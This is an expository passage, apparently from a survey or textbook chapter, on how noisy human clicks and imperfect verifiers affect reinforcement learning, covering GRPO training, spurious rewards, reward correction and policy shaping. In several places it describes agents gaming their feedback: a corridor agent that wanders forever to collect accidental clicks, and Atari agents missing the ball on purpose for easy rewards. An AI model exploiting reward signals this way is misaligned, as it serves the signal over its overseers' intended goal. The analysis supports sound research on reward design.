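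Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, extended simulation beyond comparisons by generating six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations (which they call descriptive feedback), and comparisons between such groups. To make the errors comparable, they added the same kind of noise to all six, drawn from a bell curve cut off at the ends so that ratings stay on the scale. For comparisons, they added the noise to each clip's reward before comparing the clips, so the order is reversed more often when the rewards are close, much as with Stoc. For demonstrations, they added it to the recorded states and actions.

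The agents often performed surprisingly well, even when the noise had made the reward model much less accurate. The effect depended on the task, though, and noise reduced a simulated swimmer's performance more than a simulated hopper's. Descriptive feedback was the most robust, and moderate noise sometimes improved results. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the reward model from responding to tiny differences. I would treat the improvements with caution because there were only three training runs per noise level. They also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward predicted the agent's performance poorly, so an experimenter who tests only the reward model may draw the wrong conclusion.

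They concede that the noise they add to comparisons may understate human error, because people also misclick or misunderstand the task. Someone who misclicks can choose a terrible clip over an excellent one, which their method makes unlikely. Independent random noise also can't reproduce the consistent errors of someone who has misunderstood the task.

### Do simulated mistakes resemble human ones?

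Ibarz and colleagues compared two sources of judgements by training agents on nine Atari games. One was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. The other was human contractors, who watched pairs of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In the full version, each agent learned from 6,800 comparisons and from recordings of an expert player.

| Game | Human judgements compared with the program's |
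|---|---|
| Beamrider | Better |
| Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong | Clearly worse |
| Most of the others | Similar |

The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. To test whether these errors explained the human disadvantage, Ibarz and colleagues made the program give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates of 5–10% did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of rooms and rarely scores. Random errors can therefore explain part of the human disadvantage in that game, but they don't explain the disadvantage in Pong or Breakout.

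In those two games, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent learned to sometimes miss the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, even though their instructions told them to judge only the visible outcome. They meant to encourage exploration, but this trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. Sophie's trainers had similarly used rewards to suggest what she should do next.

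These errors depend on the behaviour being judged, so a program that flips labels at random does not produce them. *B-Pref*'s 10% error rate therefore roughly matches the number of human mistakes in Atari, but not their pattern. The comparison of learned rewards is limited because Ibarz and colleagues had only one run with human judgements to examine, and luck can matter a lot in a single run. Still, the contractors' preferences explain the agents' odd behaviour better than luck does.

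Recent comparisons of simulated and human feedback have had mixed results. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips for which the researchers had also simulated ratings. Agents trained on the human and simulated ratings performed almost equally well, although people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated teachers and 75.5 with human ones across seven sets of robot data. More than three-quarters of the gap came from one set of walking data, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. On another set, the score was higher with human teachers.

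*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found a much larger mismatch between human choices and the programmed reward, which disagreed 60% and 55% of the time on two datasets in which a simulated robot hand handles a pen. The paper treats this as noise and tests its effect by flipping labels at random in a walking task, where performance fell as the flip rate approached 50%. But carelessness alone should not push the rate above 50%, since a person who ignored the clips and guessed would agree with the programmed reward about half the time. If the excess is not due to chance, people were following a different standard or the programmed reward depended on something they could not see, and random flips are a poor model of either.

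Simulated people can also respond too often. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users with 45 people who tried out AI assistants in a cooking simulator. The simulated users varied in trust and in their attitude to interruptions much as the real people did, but they spoke to the assistants far more often, possibly because the simulation repeatedly prompted them to consider speaking. A simulated clicker is similarly programmed to choose whether to press at every step. Even the 25% response rate in the table-cleaning experiments is about five times the rate Cobot got from its users.

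One remedy is to put real people into the same toy environments. *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) describes a web platform for doing this. It connects to existing environments and learning algorithms, shows the agent to participants in a browser and records what they do. In one planned use, similar to the clicker, a person watches an agent find its way through a maze and gives it timed rewards in addition to the maze's own sparse rewards. If researchers logged each press alongside the true reward, they could measure a real person's h, f and delay, then give a simulated clicker the same values. The platform was still in development when the paper was written, and the paper reports no results from participants.

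## Random errors: missed clicks and false clicks

The easiest case to analyse is a person who makes only random errors, which h and f describe completely. These errors do little harm if the agent only chooses between single actions. But if the agent also decides how long a task lasts, a few false clicks can let it earn more reward by failing than by succeeding.

### The average reward

Let the true reward r be 1 if the behaviour deserves a click and 0 if it doesn't. The expected observed reward is then

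$$E[\text{observed} \mid r] = h\,r + f\,(1-r) = f + (h-f)\,r$$

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for automatic graders. On average, random errors add f to every reward and shrink the difference in reward between good and bad behaviour from 1 to h − f.

Suppose the table-cleaning robot gets the table clean in 90% of attempts with a damp cloth and 30% with a dry one. If the person clicks for 80% of clean tables (h = 0.8) and 20% of dirty ones (f = 0.2), the damp cloth earns an average of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 clicks per attempt and the dry cloth earns 0.38, so the robot still learns to prefer the damp one. If h and f are both 0.5, each cloth earns 0.5 and the clicks give no information about which is better. If the person clicks for 20% of clean tables and 80% of dirty ones, the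 damp cloth earns 0.26 and the dry one 0.62. A robot that maximises clicks will then learn to choose the dry cloth, and more clicks will strengthen that preference.

The ranking of single actions is therefore preserved when h is greater than f, lost when they are equal, and reversed when f is greater. O'Neill and colleagues saw much the same pattern in people.

### The cost in trials

An agent never sees these averages, only individual clicks. Suppose it tries two actions n times each, one that always deserves a click and one that never does. The two click rates should differ by h − f, but chance moves the measured difference up and down, with a standard error of

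$$\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h) + f(1-f)}{n}}$$

For the expected difference to be z times its standard error, the agent needs

$$n = z^2\,\frac{h(1-h) + f(1-f)}{(h-f)^2}$$

trials of each action. At z = 3, click rates of 0.8 and 0.2 take 8 trials, and rates of 0.55 and 0.45 take about 446. The more reliable person gets by with about 1/56 of the trials. Most of the difference comes from the square in the denominator, since a gap six times smaller needs 36 times as many trials.

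A task with many situations requires many more trials. The simulated table-cleaning world of Cruz and colleagues had up to 371 combinations of state and action. Testing each one separately would take about 3,000 trials with the better clicker and 165,000 with the worse one. A person with a button can't supply that much feedback, though a set of software tests can.

Missed and false clicks appear equally harmful in this formula only because the agent tries both actions equally often. A beginner rarely succeeds, so most of its attempts can only produce false clicks. If one attempt in 100 deserves a click, and the person clicks at the same rates as in the corridor (h = 0.8 and f = 0.05), then 10,000 attempts produce 80 deserved clicks and 495 false ones. About six out of seven clicks are false, even though the person is far more likely to click for a success than for a failure.

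### An agent that does better never to finish

In the corridor, the goal is four steps away and the discount factor is 0.95. An agent that walks straight there has three chances of an accidental click on the way, followed by a probability of 0.8 of a click on arrival:

$$0.05\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) + 0.8 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.83$$

An agent that wanders for ever can get an accidental click at every step:

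$$0.05\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.95} = 1.0$$

So the agent gets more reward from the feedback if it never reaches the goal, even though its true reward for wandering is zero and the direct route would have earned about 0.86. Even when it is next to the goal, it should turn around, because stepping onto the goal is worth 0.8 and staying in the corridor is worth 1.0.

The two policies are equally valuable when f/(1 − γ) = h, which here gives f = 0.04. This threshold does not depend on the corridor's length, because the agent collects accidental clicks at the same rate on the way to the goal as it would by wandering. The policies differ only at the last step, where reaching the goal means giving up all future accidental clicks for one chance of a deserved one. A more patient agent is easier to mislead. At γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.008, or one accidental click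 in 125 steps.

The ranking of single actions still holds, since a step onto the goal earns more than any other single step. But each step adds f to the total, so a policy that takes more steps collects more of it. Subtracting f from every reward would remove the incentive to wander, if someone knew the rate. A time limit would help less. An agent that could keep track of time and had 20 steps would do best to wander for 16 of them and reach the goal on the last.

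Training language models usually avoids this problem, because a model that gets one reward per answer can't get a second accidental click by writing more. A longer answer may still be more likely to please a judge.

### Scoring an answer against its group

Developers often train language models with a policy-gradient method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 0 or 1. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

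$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer scores +1.73 and each failing answer scores −0.58. The update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what random errors do to these scores. A right answer earns an average reward of h and a wrong one f. Subtracting the group's average lowers both by the same amount, so their difference remains h − f. If p is the share of wrong answers, the verifier passes a share q = h − (h − f)p of all answers, and the standard deviation of a reward that is 0 or 1 is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the expected gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is therefore

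$$\frac{h-f}{\sigma}$$

When the model gets a question right half the time, the gap is 2 with a perfect verifier, 1.2 with h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, and 0.2 with h = 0.55 and f = 0.45.

To predict how accuracy changes during training, Rad and colleagues treat each question as a choice between a right and a wrong kind of answer. In the simplest version of their model, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

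$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{h-f}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Learning is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, partly because few groups then contain both right and wrong answers to compare. If the model never gets a question right, it cannot start to learn it. Otherwise, the sign of h − f decides everything. If it is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, if it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Noise should therefore affect the speed of learning but not its end point, as long as h is greater than f. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when h − f = 0.5.

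This conclusion depends on the training method. Developers often add a penalty, known as a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the effect of the reward, so the trained model stays closer to the original and its final accuracy falls too.

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They trained it on 10,239 problems, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, and flipped the software tests' verdicts at set rates. They measured accuracy on 594 separate problems and averaged it over five runs. The untrained model solved 12.8% of these problems.

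| h | f | h − f | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The threshold appears at the theoretically predicted point. The claim that noise leaves the end point unchanged is harder to judge, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell where the curves would have ended.

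The last row is also odd because a slightly misleading verifier destroyed nearly all of the model's ability in the time a fairly good one took to add six points. One possible reason, according to Rad and colleagues, is that as the model got worse, it wrote longer answers that exceeded the length limit. Their software gave those answers no reward, even if they were heading for a correct solution. These extra missed clicks would have lowered h further.

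### Missed clicks against false clicks

At h − f = 0.3, the model that received no false clicks did better than the model that received every deserved click. Rad and colleagues say that this supports their theory, but the prediction they cite favors the other model. They expect the share of wrong answers late in training to fall as 1/t², where t is training time, if no deserved click is missing, and only as 1/t otherwise.

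The formula for the gap offers a better explanation. For a question that the model gets right 13% of the time, roughly its accuracy before training, (h − f)/σ is 1.55 if all the errors are missed clicks and 0.68 if they are all false clicks. When false clicks are common, many wrong answers are rewarded too, so a right answer barely stands out from the group. In groups of only eight answers the difference is smaller, with gaps of about 0.75 and 0.60, because many groups contain no clicks. For a question that the model gets right 87% of the time, the gap is instead larger with false clicks than with missed clicks. False clicks should therefore do more harm when the model is usually wrong, and missed clicks when it is usually right.

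Verifiers differ in which kind of error they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, includes rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker, which extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These rates give h − f ≈ 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

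Cai and colleagues also trained four models with each type of verifier. The figures are average percentage accuracies on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |

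The checker did better than the judge every time, and the judge left the Llama model worse than before. In another condition, the judge re-examined only the answers the checker had rejected. This should recover missed clicks, but three of the four models were slightly less accurate than with the checker alone, perhaps because the judge also let some wrong answers through. A judge's errors are unlikely to be random, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of f.

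Missed clicks also do harm. Gupta and Joshi summarise work by Xu and colleagues in which a rule-based verifier rejected 226,000 answers, 38.5% of which were right. Correcting such errors raised final accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. False clicks sometimes do almost no harm. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with software tests that let some faulty programs through, its training reward rose by 8.37 points, but its accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.20. On inspection, only about half of the programs that passed these tests but failed stricter ones were wrong.

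### Agents that act in an environment

False clicks are especially likely with video and screen images, because a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, can misclassify a scene that resembles success as success. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) includes an early comparison in simulated worlds with rare rewards.

False rewards lowered agents' final scores more than missing rewards did. Some of the rewards also came at places other than the goal.

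In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained agents to operate a desktop computer by clicking, typing and scrolling. Software rarely signals that a user's task is complete, so a vision-language model judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had succeeded. Because the model judged only at the end, the agent couldn't collect rewards by stalling, as an agent could in the corridor.

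Sumyk and Kosovan used the same formula for the expected reward and measured the judge's error rates on a separate set of tasks. In tests on macOS, Windows and Linux, training on the judge's raw verdicts raised the success rate by about 7.5 percentage points on average over an agent without this training, and correcting the rewards for the measured error rates added another 5.1. Sumyk and Kosovan consider false clicks especially harmful because these reinforce failed attempts, but they did not vary the two kinds of error separately.

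In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) simulated people who give graded ratings to an agent's actions, and added bell-curve noise of 10% to 30% to the ratings. The agents moved through small grids or controlled simulated walking bodies. With standard learning methods, safety violations rose almost in proportion to the noise, while a method that gives less weight to uncertain rewards kept them near zero. A rating with 30% noise may be only slightly too high, whereas a click is either right or wrong, so these noise percentages cannot be converted into values of h or f.

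### Errors that repeat

The calculations so far assume that the verifier's errors are independent, but a fixed set of software tests repeats its mistakes. Researchers who inject noise into training must therefore choose whether to flip each verdict separately, all the verdicts on one question, or only the verdicts on certain answers. This choice greatly affects the results.

Lv and colleagues flipped every verdict on a random share of the questions. As Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with verdicts flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts for h = f. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where h − f is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The effect of noise evidently depends on the model as well as the error rate. Qwen's large gain also suggests that it could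 already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to present its answers properly, which may take little reliable feedback.

Plesner and colleagues compared two ways of flipping the verdicts of software tests. When they flipped the verdicts for whole groups of answers, in up to 15% of groups, the best validation reward stayed within two points of the best reward without noise. Flipping the verdicts for 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though the smaller share of flips made h − f higher.

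The way GRPO computes scores may explain this. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, flipping all eight verdicts leaves the rewards equal, so the model doesn't change. Flipping only one verdict gives that wrong answer a score of +2.65 and the others −0.38, so training makes an arbitrary wrong answer more likely. These updates favour no particular wrong answer on average, but each one still changes the model in a random direction.

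El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts independently of one another and saw losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They had switched off clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a piece of text. Gupta and Joshi note that switching it back on in a short test recovered about six points, so part of the loss may have come from training without clipping.

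An experiment by Cai and colleagues fits the simple theory badly. Their simulated verifier always gave the same text the same verdict. It accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in an ordinary format, but 45% in a risky one, such as a decimal or an answer outside the expected box. Right answers were still more likely than wrong ones to earn a reward in both formats (h − f was 0.75 and 0.35), yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. So a positive h − f does not guarantee improvement when errors depend on the form of an answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) similarly reports controlled experiments in which consistent errors delayed, stalled or ruined training, depending on which answers they affected.

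### Wrong labels and meaningless rewards

Some experiments appear to show that a model can learn from rewards that contain no correct information. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models became much better at mathematics when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards. One is a coin flip, another reverses every correct verdict, and the third rewards agreement with a wrong answer that the model often gives. Zhu and Kang (2026) report in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that Shao and colleagues found that training on wrong labels raised MATH-500 scores by up to 24 points, to within 5 points of the scores from training on correct labels.

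A coin flip has h = f, so it should teach the model nothing. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the surprising gains to data contamination: the model had already seen the test problems in its original training. Random rewards could then bring out remembered answers without improving the model's reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by tracing how training changes the model's internal layers and identifying some that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what needs explaining.

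*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes clipping as the explanation instead. When rewards are random, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are and add no information about which answers are right. If the model already gives the right answer more often than any other, making its answers less varied could raise its accuracy. The two explanations are compatible, since a model is likely to favour an answer it has memorized.

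Shao and colleagues took their wrong labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that had been marked wrong, but Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang then checked the data more fully with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection. They removed 16.4% of it and kept 12,769 problems whose labels really were wrong.

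They then trained the same model again. With only wrong labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct ones, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. The tests included competition problems published after the model's last update, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

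Still, the model trained on wrong labels did better than the untrained model on its first attempt, which seems to conflict with the rule that h must exceed f. The rule treats all wrong answers alike, but a wrong label rewards only one of them. An answer must also be in the expected format to earn a reward, so the model can learn the format even though every label is wrong. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the trained model's success rate was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than the untrained model's, so the range of problems it could solve had shrunk.

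The model also received an average reward 149% higher for the wrong labels than for right ones, because the wrong labels came from its own mistakes. A person whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's would be less likely to reward exactly the errors it already tends to make.

In another condition, Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This does not refute the claim about coin flips, because the two rewards work differently. A coin flip rewards about half of all answers regardless of their content, while a random label rewards almost none. When one of 16 answers matches the random label, that answer gets a score of +3.87. These rare accidental matches may have damaged the model.

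Zhu and Kang also tested real human mistakes. They found errors in 372 (62%) of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on corrected ones. This is probably the most relevant result for a developer deciding whether to pay for better labels, although the dataset was small and most of its examples had errors.

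The experiments' results differ less than the papers' conclusions. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, the model's MATH-500 score fell by 3.8 points, which they took as a sign of robustness. When Zhu and Kang gave half of the questions wrong labels, the score on the same test fell by a little over 3 points, which they call destructive. The results diverge at higher noise levels because flipping the rewards on a question gives credit to every wrong answer, while a wrong label gives credit to only one.

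When rewards are assigned by coin flip, how much a model improves seems to depend mostly on the model and the test. Qwen2.5-Math gained a great deal on familiar mathematics problems, but Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points when Rad and colleagues gave it random rewards for writing programs.

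## Correcting for errors when the person's reliability can be estimated

The agent in the corridor did best by wandering because it received an average of 0.05 mistaken clicks per step. Anyone who knows the person's hit rate and false-click rate can correct the rewards to remove the average effect of these clicks before the agent learns from them. Finding the rates is harder because the clicks don't show which of them were mistakes.

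### The corrected reward

The average observed reward is f + (h − f)r, where r is the true reward. Solving for r suggests replacing each observed reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\text{click} - f}{h - f}$$

where "click" is 1 for a click and 0 for silence. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, derive an equivalent formula and call the result a surrogate reward. If the behaviour deserves a click, the corrected reward averages (h − f)/(h − f) = 1. If it doesn't, the average is (f − f)/(h − f) = 0. So the corrected reward equals the true reward on average.

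In the corridor example, where h = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the correction turns a click into a reward of 1.27 and silence into a reward of −0.07. When the agent wanders, the occasional 1.27 for an accidental click and the frequent −0.07 for silence cancel out on average, so wandering is worth 0. Walking straight to the goal is worth 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, the same as under the true reward.

However, the correction makes individual rewards vary more. When the agent reaches the goal, the true reward is always 1, so its variance is 0. The raw click has a variance of h(1 − h) = 0.16, and the correction multiplies this by 1/(h − f)² ≈ 1.78, giving 0.28. As f approaches h, the variance grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges to the best policy with corrected rewards, but their guarantee may require up to 1/(h − f)² times as many samples as learning from true rewards.

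The correction helps when policies collect different amounts of the constant f, as they do in the corridor. It doesn't make good actions easier to tell from bad ones, because it multiplies the gap between their rewards and the random variation by the same factor. In GRPO, the correction has no effect if h is greater than f and both rates are the same for every answer in a group, because scoring answers against their group already removes the constant and the scaling factor.

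For rewards with more than two levels, Wang and colleagues invert a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true reward is observed as each possible reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the table to errors that produce observed rewards on a continuous scale.

Wang and colleagues tested the correction on five Atari games. At an error rate of 30%, correcting with the true rates improved the score in every game. When the agent had to estimate the rates, the combined score still rose by 80.8%, but about 70% of that gain came from one game, Carnival. The score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262, and in Phoenix it hardly changed.

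### How good the estimate has to be

Suppose someone measures h correctly in the corridor but estimates f as 0.02 instead of 0.05. An ordinary step then still has an average reward of (0.05 − 0.02)/0.78 ≈ 0.038. Wandering is worth 0.77 and walking straight to the goal is worth 0.97, so the agent still finishes. It does so for any estimate of f above about 0.011. An error in h matters even less, provided the estimate of h stays above the estimate of f, because it only multiplies all the rewards by the same number.

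A more patient agent needs a more accurate estimate. At γ = 0.99, the estimate has to exceed 0.042. Overestimating f adds a small penalty to every ordinary step. In the corridor, this only gives the agent more incentive to finish quickly, but in a task that ends when a robot falls over, the agent could learn to fall over to avoid further penalties.

One way to measure f is to review recorded steps that deserved no click and count how many got one. With 200 such steps, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.02 and 0.08, which is good enough at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.99, the same level of confidence takes about 3,300 steps.

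Wang and colleagues let the agent estimate the error rates without any review. For each action in each state, it takes the most frequent reward it has received as the true one and counts how often the others differ from it. This works only if the true reward for an action in a given state is always the same. Otherwise, if wiping the table with a cloth earns a click half the time, the agent can't tell whether the cloth works half the time and the person clicks correctly, or the cloth always works and the person misses half the successes.

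The vote also fails when the person is often silent. If h is below 0.5, silence is the most common response even to good actions, so the vote would mark every action as not deserving a click. This method would have failed with Cobot's users, who responded to only about one action in 20.

### Clicks as labels on actions

Feedback can also serve as evidence about which action is right, without ever becoming a reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, built a method called Advise on this idea. Their trainer labels an action "right" or "wrong" after the agent takes it. A label arrives with probability L and is correct with probability C. For each action in each state, the agent counts the "right" labels minus the "wrong" ones. If this difference is Δ, the probability that the action is right is

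$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

The formula starts from even odds. At C = 0.8, each "right" label multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" label divides them by 4. When Δ = 3, the odds are 64 to 1, and the probability is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 0.985. Only the difference matters, so 13 "right" labels and 10 "wrong" ones give the same probability as three "right" labels alone. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one best action, so a label in favour of one action counts against the others.

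The agent also learns from the environment's reward, using a version of Q-learning that estimates how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the labels and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a state has two actions, and the agent estimates from its own experience that the one with Δ = 3 has a 30% chance of being the best. If the other action has no labels, the combined probability that the Δ = 3 action is the best is about 96.5%.

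The agent can't gain reward by collecting labels, because they don't count toward its sum of future rewards. However, Advise needs a trainer who judges individual actions. The person in the corridor example intends to click only when the agent arrives, so the clicks don't show which way to walk before then.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer on two small games. In Pac-Man, played on a five-by-five grid, the agent had to eat two food pellets and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, played on a four-by-four grid, it had to cross a road without hitting two cars or two water hazards. A win added 500 points, a loss subtracted 500, and each step subtracted 1. A person had marked the best action in every state.

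The experiments compared Advise with three methods that turn each label into points. Reward Shaping adds these points to the game's reward, and Action Biasing adds them to the Q-values only when the agent chooses an action. Control Sharing sometimes chooses the action from the feedback alone. The results below are averages over 500 runs of 300 games each. They show the gain in total reward over a learner without feedback, as a fraction of the highest possible total.

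| Trainer | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Reward Shaping | Control Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
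| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The published table appears to have the values of L and C swapped between two conditions. It lists L = 0.1 and C = 1 under "Reduced Consistency" and L = 1 and C = 0.55 under "Reduced Frequency", but the text and figures have the reverse. The scores match the headings, since the text also reports the worst result under reduced consistency.

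Advise came first in six of the eight cases. With the moderately reliable trainer in Pac-Man, it did worse than both Action Biasing and Reward Shaping. Griffith and colleagues suggest that feedback there was frequent enough for Action Biasing's stronger push towards the goal to help. In Frogger at C = 0.55, Action Biasing was slightly ahead, but by less than the variation between runs. Advise also had the advantage of receiving the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for a perfect trainer.

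The problem from the corridor example also occurred in practice with Reward Shaping. When feedback was rare or unreliable, the agent could get stuck in endless loops. In Frogger, this happened whenever a label was worth more than one point. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came near.

The settings of the other three methods also depended on the size of the game. In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states, only Advise still learned faster than an agent without feedback.

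Advise needs an estimate of C, and Griffith and colleagues tested what happens when that estimate is wrong. With a true C of 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the agent ignore nearly all the feedback, while an estimate of 1.0 made it learn faster than the correct value did. They warn that overestimates can lead to a worse final policy if feedback is rare. According to the formula, an agent that assumes C = 1 rules out an action after a single "wrong" label. It never tries the action again, so if the label was mistaken, the agent receives no further labels that could correct it.

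### Labels from real people

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested the method with 26 volunteers, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Agents then learned to play over the course of 1,000 games with the help of these labels, with C assumed to be 0.7. A simulated trainer labelled the same videos for comparison.

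| Source of labels | Average score, one board | Average score, another board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated trainer to do better. But it was based on only one winning strategy, so it marked good moves as wrong when they belonged to another, while the volunteers accepted several ways to win. A simulated trainer with C = 1 may therefore be a poor upper limit for human feedback if it counts too few strategies as correct.

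The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. The agents learned faster when they treated silence as approval, even when the experimenters had told the volunteers that it would mean disapproval. This doesn't prove that people are silent when they approve. The play in the videos was better than random, so even marking every action as good worked better than marking every action as bad.

The volunteers judged recordings, so the experiment didn't test whether their standards would change as an agent improved. Cederborg and colleagues also acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once may misjudge it again, but the formula treats every label as independent evidence. At C = 0.7, three labels in favour of an action give it odds of about 13 to 1. If all three come from the same misunderstanding, they provide little more evidence than one label, which gives odds of about 2.3 to 1.

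### Estimating the trainer's reliability during learning

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise so that the agent estimates C for each trainer as it learns. The agent first works out how likely an action is to be the best, using its Q-values and the labels so far. It then calculates what share of the trainer's labels are probably correct. If an action is 90% likely to be the best and has eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, the estimate is

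$$C = \frac{0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 2}{10} = 0.74$$

The agent uses the new C to update the probability that the action is best, then repeats both steps. It averages the results over the situations it encounters, giving more weight to those where it has more evidence.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this in the small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, with C ranging from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer commented on a fifth of the actions. The estimates of C approached the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer.

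A trainer with C = 0.2 helped about as much as one with C = 0.8. The first trainer is wrong four times out of five, so their "right" label divides the odds that the action is right by 4, just as a "wrong" label from the second trainer does. An agent that knows C can therefore reverse the first trainer's advice. A trainer with C = 0.5 is useless because their labels leave the odds unchanged. But if the agent assumes that C is 0.8, a trainer who is usually wrong does serious harm.

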